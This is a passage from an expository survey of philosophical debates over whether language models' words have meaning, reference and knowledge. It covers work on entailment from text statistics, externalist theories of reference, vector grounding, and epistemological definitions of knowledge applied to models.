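Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether ordinary training achieves what Theorem 1 allows. They invented a language of logical formulas that combine T (true) and F (false) with "and", "or" and "not". Their training data were 819.2 million equations between formulas with the same truth value, such as (T and F) = (F or F). T and F never stood alone on one side, so no equation directly gave a formula's value. One model learned to predict the next token, like GPT-2, and another learned to fill in missing tokens, like RoBERTa. Both had about 87 million parameters.

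For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same models on a non-transparent version of the language. The grammar was unchanged, but "not T" could now turn every T in a neighbouring part of the formula into an F, and "not F" could do the reverse. They trained probes to tell from a model's internal states whether two new formulas had the same truth value. They also tested, without a probe, whether the model gave the right truth value a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

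| Test | Next-token model, transparent | Next-token model, not transparent | Gap-filling model, transparent | Gap-filling model, not transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Probe that weighs all tokens | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| No probe | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

The 82.5 is an average over five runs of the probe, one of which failed completely. The other four averaged about 91.

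These results count against part of Bender and Koller's argument. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", got useless answers, and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. Wu and colleagues' models learned to evaluate formulas from text alone. But that text was unusually helpful because it included equations like $a = a$, whereas ordinary text seldom includes sentences like "Corgis are corgis". When the data contained only equations of the form $a = b$, the simple probe scored 50.5 on the next-token model. It scored 92.7 when the data also included $a = a$ and $b = b$, and 98.8 with $b = a$ as well.

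The drop from 98.8 to 79.9 shows that dependence on context makes a language harder to learn. It isn't an example of Theorem 2, which applies to a class of languages that the learner can't tell apart. If there is only one language and its denotations are computable, emulation is always possible, because the designer can build the rules into the learner.

English has contexts that behave similarly. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, even though both names refer to the same man. Such contexts are called referentially opaque. Wu and colleagues proved that no language with opaque contexts is strongly transparent, provided that the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its parts.

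They then tested GPT-2-XL and BERT-large on pairs like "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". She might want one without the other if she doesn't know that Gagarin was the first person in space. A probe scored 100% on simple sentences, but it could have relied on verbs like "wants". When every sentence combined a "wants" clause with an ordinary one, the presence of such a verb no longer indicated the answer, and the scores fell to 50.4% and 51.0%. This is weak evidence about the limits of text, since it comes from one simple kind of probe on two models that are now very old.

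### Entailment from how people talk

The positive results don't depend on an oracle. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen start with speakers who pick sentences at random from those they believe to be true. They prove that $x$ entails $y$ if and only if

$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

where $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text starts with $x$ followed by $y$.

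For example, suppose half of the speakers have one cat and half have two, and they can say only "I have a cat" or "I have two cats". Speakers with one cat always say the first sentence, and speakers with two choose between the sentences at random each time.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have a cat | 0.125 |
| I have two cats | I have two cats | 0.125 |
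| I have a cat | I have two cats | 0.125 |
| I have a cat | I have a cat | 0.625 |

After "I have two cats", "I have a cat" is exactly as likely as a repetition, so the first sentence entails the second. After "I have a cat", a repetition is five times as likely as "I have two cats", so "I have a cat" does not entail "I have two cats". In general, anyone who has said $x$ could repeat it, but only those who believe $y$ could then say $y$. After $x$, $y$ is therefore as likely as a repetition only if nobody could believe $x$ without $y$ being true as well.

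Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random. The main theorem is about speakers who try to be informative and brief, and for them $x$ entails $y$ if and only if

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x, \text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y, \text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the speaker stops. If $x$ entails $y$, then saying $y$ after $x$ is as uninformative as saying $y$ twice, and both fractions reflect only the effort of saying $y$ instead of stopping. According to *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, a later correction added an exception: the equation can also hold for rare pairs of sentences that almost contradict each other.

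Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that applying the test by counting sentences would take about $10^{10}$ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probabilities of texts it has never seen, but the test also needs the probability of a sentence said twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that training does little to make that estimate accurate. In an artificial language with three possible states of the world, even a very simple model that processed three utterances at a time separated entailed pairs from others better than raw counts did.

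On real models, the test mostly worked in reverse, although sentences that tested "and" and "or" followed the original theory. To find out why, the 2024 follow-up searched ordinary text for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. These ranged from 0.24% of the sampled sentences in Wikipedia to 1.88% in news articles. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one in 20,000. Some writers were repeating themselves for emphasis, like a reviewer who complains about a lemon in a beer and then adds that it wasn't an orange. Others were summing up or drawing a conclusion.

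So text does carry information about entailment, but decoding it requires knowing how people talk. The researchers compared the test's results with entailments that people had labelled, and found that the test was reversed. Someone with only the probabilities and the original theory would have sorted many of the pairs the wrong way round. This supports a weaker version of Bender and Koller's claim, namely that a learner needs some help from outside the text to interpret it.

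A more general theorem by Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen states that text probabilities determine, in principle, a relation such as entailment if any two interpretations of the language that differ on the relation would give some text different probabilities. The theorem doesn't supply a method for finding the relation or guarantee that a computer could carry one out. It is compatible with the impossibility result about secret numbers, because exact probabilities for infinitely many texts would cover the programs that a finite learner never asks about. It also concerns relations between sentences, not which objects the words refer to. Two interpretations could give the same entailments and produce exactly the same text, yet assign different objects to the words.

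### Two worlds with the same word statistics

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses this last possibility to argue that language models understand nothing. In Nissani's simplified picture, a community has a set of concepts, one word for each concept, and a table of how probable each word is after each context. A second community, in a very different world, shares none of these concepts. It could still have the same number of concepts and, Nissani argues, approximately the same table. Since words are arbitrary, it could even use the same words. A language model trained on the first community's text learns only the table, which fits both worlds, so nothing it has learned determines which world its words are about. Nissani calls this an inherent ambiguity barrier.

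The step about the tables is doubtful. Nissani defends it with the maxim that whatever exists is possible. The first community's table shows only that a community with its concepts can have such a table, not that a community with entirely different concepts can. "Wet" is likely to appear near "rain" because rain makes things wet. If the second community's table matched the first's everywhere, its concepts would have to be related in much the same way as the first community's, so the two communities' worlds would have much in common.

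Word statistics don't always determine what words refer to, and small examples of this are easy to find. In a card game where hearts and diamonds play identical roles, swapping the two names throughout the records would leave the statistics unchanged, so a reader who had only the records could never find out which suit was which. The reader could still learn the rules and predict who would win, which an inferential role theorist would count as a grasp of meaning.

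The argument also seems to imply that people don't understand their own words. People learn about the world through signals from their senses, and a computer connected to a brain in a vat could in principle produce the same signals. If evidence that fits two worlds can't support understanding, neither can these signals. Nissani answers that people, unlike language models, also learn the concepts of their own world and which words go with them. But the signals don't identify the world they come from, any more than text does. A person's concepts must then be about this world because of something like the fact that this world produced them. Replies based on causal theories of reference start from the fact that a model's training text also came from one community and not the other.

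Nissani adds that current language models evidently have no set of concepts. Their architecture alone can't establish this, because training might produce such a set, and researchers have decoded the states of running programs from models' hidden layers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) takes a more moderate view, comparing language to a shared codebook. A model trained on text can recover which entries are similar and how they combine. The proofs and experiments on entailment support that much.

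### What a single utterance leaves out

Denotation is narrower than the communicative intent with which Bender and Koller began. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, returned to intent and calculated how well anyone could recover it from an utterance alone. They write $M$ for the intended meaning, $U$ for the utterance and $C$ for the context, and split the uncertainty that remains after hearing the utterance into two parts:

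$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even if the listener knew the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would resolve. If "Slab!" is equally likely to mean "Bring me a slab" or "Watch out for that slab", and the context always makes clear which, the second part is one bit and the first is zero. Nobody who has only the word can be right more than half of the time. Cheng and Cotterell derive a similar upper limit on accuracy for any number of meanings, and another for continuous meanings such as colours.

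They tested this on about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the context makes it obvious, and 20.3% of the lines omitted one. The task was to name the intended pronoun from the line alone, and the highest achievable accuracy was estimated at about 94%. Copying the pronoun when there was one and guessing "I" otherwise scored 85%. Probes on six language models, three of which had also learned from images, did little better.

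The ceiling is sound, but it comes from missing context at the moment of interpretation. It applies to any listener, however they learned the language, so it doesn't support a conclusion about training on text. A native speaker who saw one subtitle and nothing else would face the same ceiling. The models that had learned from images got no picture of the scene during the test, so they couldn't use what they had learned. Cheng and Cotterell's definition of context also includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot normally receives.

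### Half full and half empty

In a text that states that a 200 ml glass contains 100 ml, "The glass is half full" and "The glass is half empty" are both true. So is "Snow is white", which shows that a single context isn't enough to compare meanings. If the text instead states that the glass contains 150 ml, the two glass sentences become false, while "Snow is white" stays true. As long as "half" means exactly half, the two glass sentences have the same truth value in every such context, so this definition gives them the same meaning, as a theory of truth conditions should. Like such a theory, it can't distinguish between sentences that are always true.

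Opaque contexts complicate the treatment of meaning as denotation. "Mary is glad that the glass is half full" could be true when "Mary is glad that the glass is half empty" is false. If "the glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty" still have the same denotation, and being glad also depends on how someone thinks of a fact, then denotation isn't all there is to meaning.

It is also doubtful whether the test for informative speakers would find the equivalence. If hearers take "half empty" as a sign that the glass used to be fuller, as Fisher suggests, the sentence still adds something after "The glass is half full". It is then more likely to follow than a repetition would be, so the two fractions differ and the test misses an entailment that holds. A learner might do better with the many written remarks about optimists and pessimists describing the same glass, which come close to stating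 that the two sentences are equivalent. But the learner would have to recognise them as statements of equivalence, which is the same condition that Bender and Koller set for unit tests.

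## Meaning as reference fixed by causal history

Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, above all on where the speaker got the word. According to externalists, the reader who couldn't tell hearts from diamonds in the records of a card game can still use the word "hearts" to refer to hearts. The reader got the word from people who were handling real cards when they wrote the records, and that history can determine which suit the word refers to even if the text alone doesn't.

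Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, adapts an example from Kripke, whose theory of names is the model for this view. Martha has lived for years with an isolated community in the South Pacific. She first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. When she repeats this, she is talking about Obama, although she couldn't pick him out of a crowd and the one thing she has heard about him is false. By this standard, Bender and Koller ask too much of their octopus, because "coconut" could refer to coconuts in its messages even if the octopus couldn't pick one out.

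In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words like "water". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like H2O. In 1750, before anyone could analyse either liquid, a speaker on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and sensations. Yet the Earth speaker's "water" referred to H2O and the double's referred to XYZ, because those were the liquids each community had been using the word for.

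### Identical models, different meanings

Suppose a developer on each planet trains a language model on everything written there up to 1750. The planets match, so the texts are identical. If both developers start from the same random parameters and follow the same procedure, they get identical models. An externalist would say that "water" still refers to H2O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's.

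This rules out any definition of the form

$$\text{ref}(w) = f(m, w)$$

where $w$ is a word and $m$ is the full list of a model's parameters. A function returns one value for each input, and here the inputs are the same on both planets while the referents differ. Adding the model's output probabilities doesn't help, because the parameters determine them. The function needs the model's history $h$ as a further input:

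$$\text{ref}(w) = f(m, h, w)$$

The definition of meaning by possible continuations has no such input, so it gives "water" the same meaning in both models. Its defenders could reply that they are defining the part of meaning that the two models share.

If causal history fixes reference, a researcher who wants to find out what a word in a model's output refers to would have to examine the training text and trace where it came from. Developers often keep that text secret.

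Reference alone also doesn't determine whether "The glass is half full" and "The glass is half empty" are equivalent. Both are about the same glass, but so is "The glass is dirty". Causal history can fix which things "glass" applies to, but establishing that the first two sentences are equivalent requires a further theory of how words combine into truth conditions.

### Joining the chain

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They answered the argument that nobody can get reference out of strings of symbols alone by noting that these strings have a history, since people wrote them to talk about things. If people can inherit reference through such a history, perhaps models can too. They left open whether a speaker also needs certain intentions, which a model might be unable to form.

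Kripke did require an intention. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides that this would be a nice name for a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor when they call the aardvark. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, and so no intentions, and argues that their words can refer anyway:

1. Once Martha has learned Obama's name, her later uses refer to him as long as she doesn't decide to use the name for something else. People mostly use names automatically, without any particular intention about whom they refer to.
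2. Learning the name takes more, because something must connect Martha's future use with other people's past use. For her, this is an intention to use the name as they do.
3. The only purpose of that intention is to secure continuity. In a model, the design secures it, because developers build the model to use words as its training text uses them.

Koch concludes that names in a model's output refer to whatever they refer to in the training text, and extends the conclusion to words for kinds of things. The conclusion does not cover whether the model itself refers to anything by using these words.

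Shared names are a difficulty for this argument. "Tom Jones" is the name of a Welsh singer, an American lyricist and the hero of a novel by Henry Fielding, and training mixes text about all three in the same parameters. Koch's model has no particular person in mind when it uses the name, as a human speaker usually does. The surrounding words often make clear who is meant, but relying on them seems to reintroduce descriptions into a theory designed to do without them. Koch could answer that these words only select a causal chain and needn't describe anyone correctly, so "Tom Jones, the singer from Scotland" still refers to the Welsh singer.

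In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) denies that there is a causal chain, because training uses online posts only as data about which words follow which. Someone could likewise count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. Wheeler still holds that a model's sentences are true or false, because its designers intended it to produce true ones. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can be right or wrong although it has no intentions. Similarly, if Wheeler and his son, both named Samuel, shared an e-mail account, an automatic message from the bank to "SAMUEL" would refer to only one of them, even though nobody at the bank had either in mind.

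The comparison with counting "and" is weak, since training keeps much of the information about how people use a word, while a count discards nearly all of it. The designers' intention that the model write true sentences also seems too general to determine whom "Einstein" refers to. In the bank's case, the form that a particular Samuel filled in determines whom the name refers to. Wheeler suggests that names in language models work more or less like descriptions, which brings back Martha's problem. If the only claim about an obscure person in the training text is false, the description fits nobody or the wrong person, while Koch's account still gives the right one.

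Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, draws on work about contrastive explanation to argue that a word's history does not generally ground its reference. A contrastive explanation explains why one thing is the case rather than another. The presence of H2O in the history of "water" may explain why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ without explaining why it refers to something rather than nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen need to explain why a model's words refer at all, because their opponents think those words refer to nothing. Koch's requirement of continuity is one attempt to provide that explanation.

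### Perception and intention

Other critics argue that continuity is not enough. Bender and Koller require communicative intent, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad requires a connection to perception. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, points out that a training text might record someone describing a beach ball in front of them as red, but a model without senses cannot describe things this way. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that the causal theory never required speakers to perceive what they name, so Martha can refer to Obama without ever having seen him.

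Green thinks models' words do refer, but for a simpler reason. The philosopher J. L. Austin defined a phatic act as, roughly, uttering words as words of a language, according to its grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka", treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs. Models are good at grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep their usual meanings.

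Koch objects that phatic acts need intentions too, since a cough that happens to sound like "go" is not an utterance of the word "go". The objection is awkward for Koch, who argues that a model's design can replace the intention to preserve reference. Green could reply that design also replaces the intention to speak English, since developers build these models to write it.

### Information, use and selection

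Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, begin with a model's internal states instead of its words. If those states are about things in the world and help to produce the output, the output gets its meaning from them. The problem they address goes back to Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every symbol is defined by more symbols. The same problem seems to arise for a language model, which computes with vectors, or lists of numbers.

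Among researchers, "grounding" can mean linking a word to stored images and movements, to other words, to entries in a database, or to an interpretation that two speakers have agreed on. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that each of these only links one representation to another, and that the grounding problem calls for referential grounding, a link between a representation and the thing it is about. They allow a possible exception for words like "and", whose inferential role may be all the meaning they have.

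They draw on theories of how brain states represent things to explain the link itself. On their account, an internal state represents a feature of the world if it meets three conditions.

1. It carries information about the feature, usually because one causes the other. Smoke carries information about fire in this way.
2. The system uses the state because of that information. Without this condition, every effect would represent its cause.
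3. A process of selection, such as evolution or learning, has kept the state because it carried the information. This gives the state a function, and with it the possibility of error.

The third condition comes from biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier hearts, and the animals that had them, in existence. A heart that stops pumping is therefore failing at its function. Similarly, evolution kept certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. When an optical illusion makes them respond where there is no edge, they misrepresent what is there.

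A model trained on text meets the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most of us know about enriched uranium and can refer to it without ever having been near any.

Selection is harder to establish, because pre-training rewards only correct predictions of text. Their main argument therefore relies on fine-tuning. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on the rankings of judges who always prefer the answer with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training keeps the internal states that help produce true answers, and it keeps them because they carry information about the world. Carrying that information is then their function, even though the model may still make many mistakes, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

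They argue more tentatively that pre-training can be enough in narrow domains. Their example is a model trained to predict Othello moves, which developed internal states that track the board and help it predict legal moves. Ordinary text follows far fewer strict rules than a board game, so they expect such cases to be limited.

The argument from fine-tuning has a gap, because judges can only prefer what they believe to be true. If they share a misconception, training keeps the states that reproduce it. Those states could be failing to track the world or succeeding in tracking the judges' opinions, and the training history fits both descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think traditional worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided in a scientific theory of representation. But the choice between the two descriptions is hard to set aside for a chatbot, because it determines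 whether repeating a popular misconception counts as an error.

Jumbly Grindrod also objected that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning determined whether a model's outputs have meaning, when pre-training accounts for most of what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive an output is and whether it is about anything are separate questions, since many simple organisms have internal states with content.

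They accept the consequence that identical models can differ in meaning. In one of their thought experiments, a developer sets a model's parameters at random and, by coincidence, gets exactly those of a fully trained model. They hold that none of this model's states is about anything, though even brief fine-tuning would begin to change that. In another, pre-training alone happens to produce the same parameters that another model reached through pre-training and fine-tuning. Only the states that got their function from pre-training are then grounded. These cases differ from Twin Earth, where identical models refer to different things, because here one of two identical models refers to less than the other, or to nothing.

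### Cameras and bodies

If fine-tuning can ground a model that has processed only text, then neither images nor a body is necessary for grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they aren't sufficient either. In SayCan, a robotic system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions and a separate controller carries them out. The language model isn't retrained on whether the actions succeed, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states represent.

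RT-2 differs because its developers trained it to turn images and instructions into actions that achieve goals. That training can select states for carrying information about objects the robot has to handle. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics fit this pattern, and that such cases are now the most interesting.

Their other example is less convincing. They doubt that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, is grounded, because its training rewards only correct matches. But next-token training rewards only correct predictions, and they accept that it can select states that track an Othello board. A photograph of a dog matches the caption "a dog" because there was a dog, so training a model to match them could similarly select states that track dogs.

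In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also tune to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents temperature or speed. They claim only that a model's states can be about things, not that the model understands those things. They also think the states may be about things that don't match any human concept.

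### Two routes from a question to an answer

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models do not solve the grounding problem but circumvent it. They use category theory, as Bradley and colleagues did, though for a different purpose. Their objects are sets, and their arrows are relations, which can link one item to several others. They compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world:

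$$\text{through texts:} \quad H \to C \to \mathrm{Pred}(W)$$

$$\text{through a model:} \quad H \to C' \to G \times C' \to O \to \mathrm{Pred}(W)$$

$H$ contains the situations of people with questions, $C$ the texts people have written, and $\mathrm{Pred}(W)$ the propositions about a set $W$ of possible worlds. On the first route, a person consults texts and interprets them. On the second, the person writes a prompt, which becomes a string of tokens in $C'$. A trained model from $G$ turns this string into an output in $O$, and the person interprets this output.

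Let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the propositions that an ideally careful person in situation $h$ could draw from reliable texts, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ those that the person gets from the model. The model is sound in that situation if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

and otherwise it is hallucinating. If reliable texts support "Snow is white" and "Snow reflects most sunlight", a model that answers "Snow is white" is sound, and one that adds "Snow is warm" is not. The standard is support, not truth. A lucky guess that no text supports is a hallucination, but a falsehood that reliable texts support is not. A model that never answers is always sound.

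The formalism is most useful for ambiguous prompts. Suppose one person types "Is mercury dangerous?" about the metal and another types the same words about the planet. The claims that are sound for both lie in the intersection of their two sets:

$$\bigcap_{h \,:\, p(h) = c'} P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

where $p(h)$ is the prompt that a person in situation $h$ writes and $c'$ is the prompt the model receives. Category theorists call this construction a right Kan extension. Here the intersection is almost empty, which is a good reason for the model to ask which mercury the person means. The diagram also separates the steps at which an answer can go wrong, including the choice of training data, the randomness of sampling and the user's interpretation.

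The diagram gives less support to the argument about grounding. Floridi and colleagues add an arrow from $H$ to $W$ for people's direct experience of the world, and the route through the model has no such arrow. They conclude that models have no unmediated access to the world and exploit text that people have already grounded. But the condition for soundness doesn't use this arrow, and whoever draws the diagram chooses whether to give people or models one. One could also add an arrow for writing, from people's experience to their texts. The world would then be connected to the trained model through those texts, which is the indirect connection that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on.

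The diagram clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Both sides agree that models depend on people's contact with the world, but they disagree about whether an output has meaning without a reader. In the diagram, an output expresses a proposition only when a user interprets it. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a grounded output would still be about uranium even if nobody were left to read it.

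### Which combinations have defenders

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the positions by four yes-or-no questions. Do models have inferential meaning, which consists in relations between pieces of text? Do their words refer because of the models' internal structure? Do they refer because of external causes such as training data? Or do external causes produce reference only in chatbots, which have learned from human feedback? Answering yes to both of the last two questions is inconsistent, which leaves 12 of the 16 possible combinations. Five of these already had defenders, and Søgaard adds a sixth.

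| Inferential meaning | Reference from internal structure | Reference from external causes | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Yes | No | No | Baggio and Murphy |
| Yes | Yes | No | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| Yes | No | All models | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| Yes | No | Chatbots only | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Yes | Yes | All models | Søgaard |

Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024) is a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Søgaard reports that Baggio and Murphy accept the externalist account for some kinds of words but not as a general theory of reference. The entry for Coelho Mollo and Millière doesn't quite fit the final version of their paper, where they argue that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough.

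Of the six consistent combinations that no one defends, five accept reference but deny inferential meaning. That position can make sense on a causal theory, since a very poor model could refer to Obama by reproducing his name from its training text while getting every inference about him wrong. The sixth holds that internal structure gives all models reference, but that external causes give it only to chatbots.

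Søgaard's argument for internal structure is based on translation. The vectors for words in different languages form similar shapes, so a program can line them up and extract a bilingual dictionary without translated examples. Programs have matched word vectors with those of image models in a similar way. Søgaard calls this weak reference, because it connects words to another representation of the world and not to the world itself. Even a perfect match would not determine which liquid "water" refers to in Putnam's case, since the vectors for the word on Earth and Twin Earth would be identical.

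Søgaard objects to the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a pre-trained model that already converses so well that fine-tuning leaves every parameter unchanged. On that view, the fine-tuned copy would refer and the original wouldn't. If people then shared both online, some of the identical copies in circulation would refer and others wouldn't. Søgaard finds this absurd, but an externalist has already accepted something similar about Twin Earth. A perfect forgery of a banknote is also physically identical to a real one, and is a forgery only because of its history. If the objection works, it counts against any theory on which history fixes reference, including the external half of Søgaard's own position.

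Søgaard also argues that externalism makes reference too easy. Suppose two models start from different random parameters and train on the same text, in which Benny slams a door. Both learn to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one associates doors with slamming and the other associates them with Benny. Because their training data are the same, a purely external theory gives no reason to say that the first understands the sentence better. Under the same theory, even a model that had learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops would count as referring. An externalist can answer that "door" refers to doors in both models, and that the models differ in what they have learned about doors.

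## Knowledge: five definitions from epistemology applied to language models

The names in a model's output can refer to Lionel Messi and Inter Miami even if the model gets everything about them wrong. Knowing that Messi plays for Inter Miami requires more than referring to them, and philosophers disagree about what else is required. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates each of five definitions from epistemology into a condition on a language model.

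| Definition of knowledge | What it requires of the model | How to test it on Messi |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true, and the model believes it as part of a consistent system of beliefs that includes whatever follows from them | Have it complete "Messi plays for", reword the question, and ask about related facts |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, and the model believes it with justification | Ask for a rationale and check it |
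| A primitive state | The model is in a state of knowing the claim, which has no simpler ingredients | Look inside the model for such a state |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | The belief comes from a good way of forming beliefs | Trace the source of the answer |
| Useful belief | The belief supports correct and relevant predictions | Set tasks that depend on where he plays |

The fact that Messi plays for Inter Miami is a convenient example because it is famous, but it hasn't always been true and won't always be. He joined the club in July 2023 and was still there on 28 November 2026, when *Inter Miami desperdició un año de Messi* (Saint Romain, 2026) reported the team's first-round exit from the play-offs.

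Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they prefer and whether language models can be said to know things. If the two groups were about equal in size, each group's percentages have a standard error of about 7 points and the difference between groups has a standard error of about 10, so only large differences between the professions would mean much.

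### True belief, and everything that follows from it

The first definition goes back to the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who argued that knowledge is merely true belief. People sometimes use the word this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of asking how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The answer may be the number who write "Vienna", whatever their reasons. People probably also use "know" in this sense in most remarks about what a chatbot knows.

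The definition requires a consistent and complete system in order to exclude isolated lucky answers. Taken literally, it implies that neither people nor models know anything, because it requires them to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. This requirement is called deductive closure, and no finite reasoner meets it in full. For example, anyone who believes "Messi plays for Inter Miami" would also have to believe "Messi plays for Inter Miami or it is raining in Oslo", and the second half could be any other sentence. Someone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem, including those that nobody has thought of.

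A workable version would sample consequences that a person could draw in one or two steps and report how many the model accepts. The choice of questions would still matter. Messi plays for Inter Miami, so he probably lives in Florida, but that doesn't follow logically. We can conclude that he plays in Major League Soccer only if we add the premise that Inter Miami does. A model that gets the league wrong might lack that premise and still know his club.

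Measuring belief by confidence creates another problem. In an appendix on epistemic logic, Fierro and colleagues use a threshold of 0.95. Suppose a model holds twenty independent claims about twenty footballers, each with a confidence of exactly 0.95. It believes every one of them, but its confidence that they are all true should be

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

so it shouldn't believe the conjunction, although the conjunction follows from the twenty beliefs. Two claims are enough to cause trouble, since $0.95^2$ is about 0.90. To reach 0.95 for all twenty together, the model would need a confidence of about 0.997 in each. Raising the threshold only postpones the failure, because for any threshold below 1, enough independent claims will bring the conjunction under it.

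Even a careful person who believes each sentence of their own book can expect it to contain a mistake, so this isn't a defect in the model. Closure is safe only for consequences of a single claim, because a coherent reasoner is at least as confident in the consequence as in the claim. For example, someone who is 95% sure that a glass is exactly half full should be at least 95% sure that it is exactly half empty. A definition could require closure only for consequences of this kind.

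The model's next-token probabilities also don't directly measure its confidence in a claim. "Messi plays for" can continue with "Inter Miami" or with "Argentina", his national team. If these continuations had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, neither would be close to 0.95, even if the model would confirm both claims when asked directly. Asking "Which club does Messi play for?" removes that ambiguity, and semantic entropy can account for different wordings of the same answer, but a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer will still appear confident.

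### Justification, and answers that are right by luck

The second definition is the traditional one, which adds justification to exclude lucky guesses, such as a correct call of a coin toss.

The simplest test is to ask the model for a rationale. It might reply that Messi left Paris Saint-Germain in 2023 and signed for Inter Miami, which is a good reason. But the model may have produced the answer in some other way and the reason only afterwards. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, cite work showing how easy it is to justify a model's decisions in ways that are unfaithful to how it made them. A good rationale shows that the model can defend the claim, but doesn't establish that the model used that reason to reach its answer.

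Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process or give a rationale. Fred Dretske liked this kind of view because it allows that frogs and dogs know things. It suits language models because it allows the same for them, and a researcher can measure their reliability by counting correct answers. Deciding which answers to count is harder. If a model were right about 98% of famous footballers and 60% of players in the lower divisions, its answer about Messi would come from a reliable process or a mediocre one, depending on whether the process is defined as "recalling famous players' clubs" or "recalling players' clubs".

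The more famous problem with justified true belief is that it can fall short of knowledge. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave an example in the eighth century. Travellers see a mirage, take it for water, and happen to find water under a rock when they reach the spot. Their belief was true and they had good reason for it, but they didn't know there was water there. Edmund Gettier published two cases of this kind in 1963, and philosophers now call all such cases Gettier cases.

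Linda Zagzebski constructs Gettier cases by starting with a belief that is justified but false, then changing the story so that the belief comes out true by luck. Suppose that early in 2023, a normally reliable newspaper falls for a hoax and reports that Messi has already joined Inter Miami. Other papers repeat the story, and a developer trains a model on them. When asked, the model answers that Messi has joined Inter Miami, which is false but well supported. In July, Messi joins the club for reasons unrelated to the hoax. The model's parameters haven't changed, and its answer is now a justified true belief, but it is still not knowledge.

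A simpler kind of case involves no hoax. Suppose a user asks whether Messi plays in Florida, and the model has learned the wrong club for him from good sources. It reasons that he plays for Orlando City, that Orlando is in Florida, and that the answer is therefore yes. A reader can find the false premise in the model's reasoning, provided that reasoning produced the answer. Philosophers tried adding a condition that knowledge must not rest on a false premise, but this doesn't help with cases that involve no inference, such as the first one, where the model only recalls what it read.

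Benchmarks can't detect either case because they score only the answer. How often models are right in this way is an empirical question. It matters most where errors tend to cancel out, as two mistakes in a long calculation can.

### What Nozick actually proposed

Fierro and colleagues credit the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to Robert Nozick. This is misleading, because the theory for which Nozick is known replaces justification with something else. Oxford Bibliographies' *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020) gives a first approximation of it with four conditions. Somebody knows a claim when all four hold, and only then:

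1. The claim is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. Had the claim been false, the person would not have believed it.
4. If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

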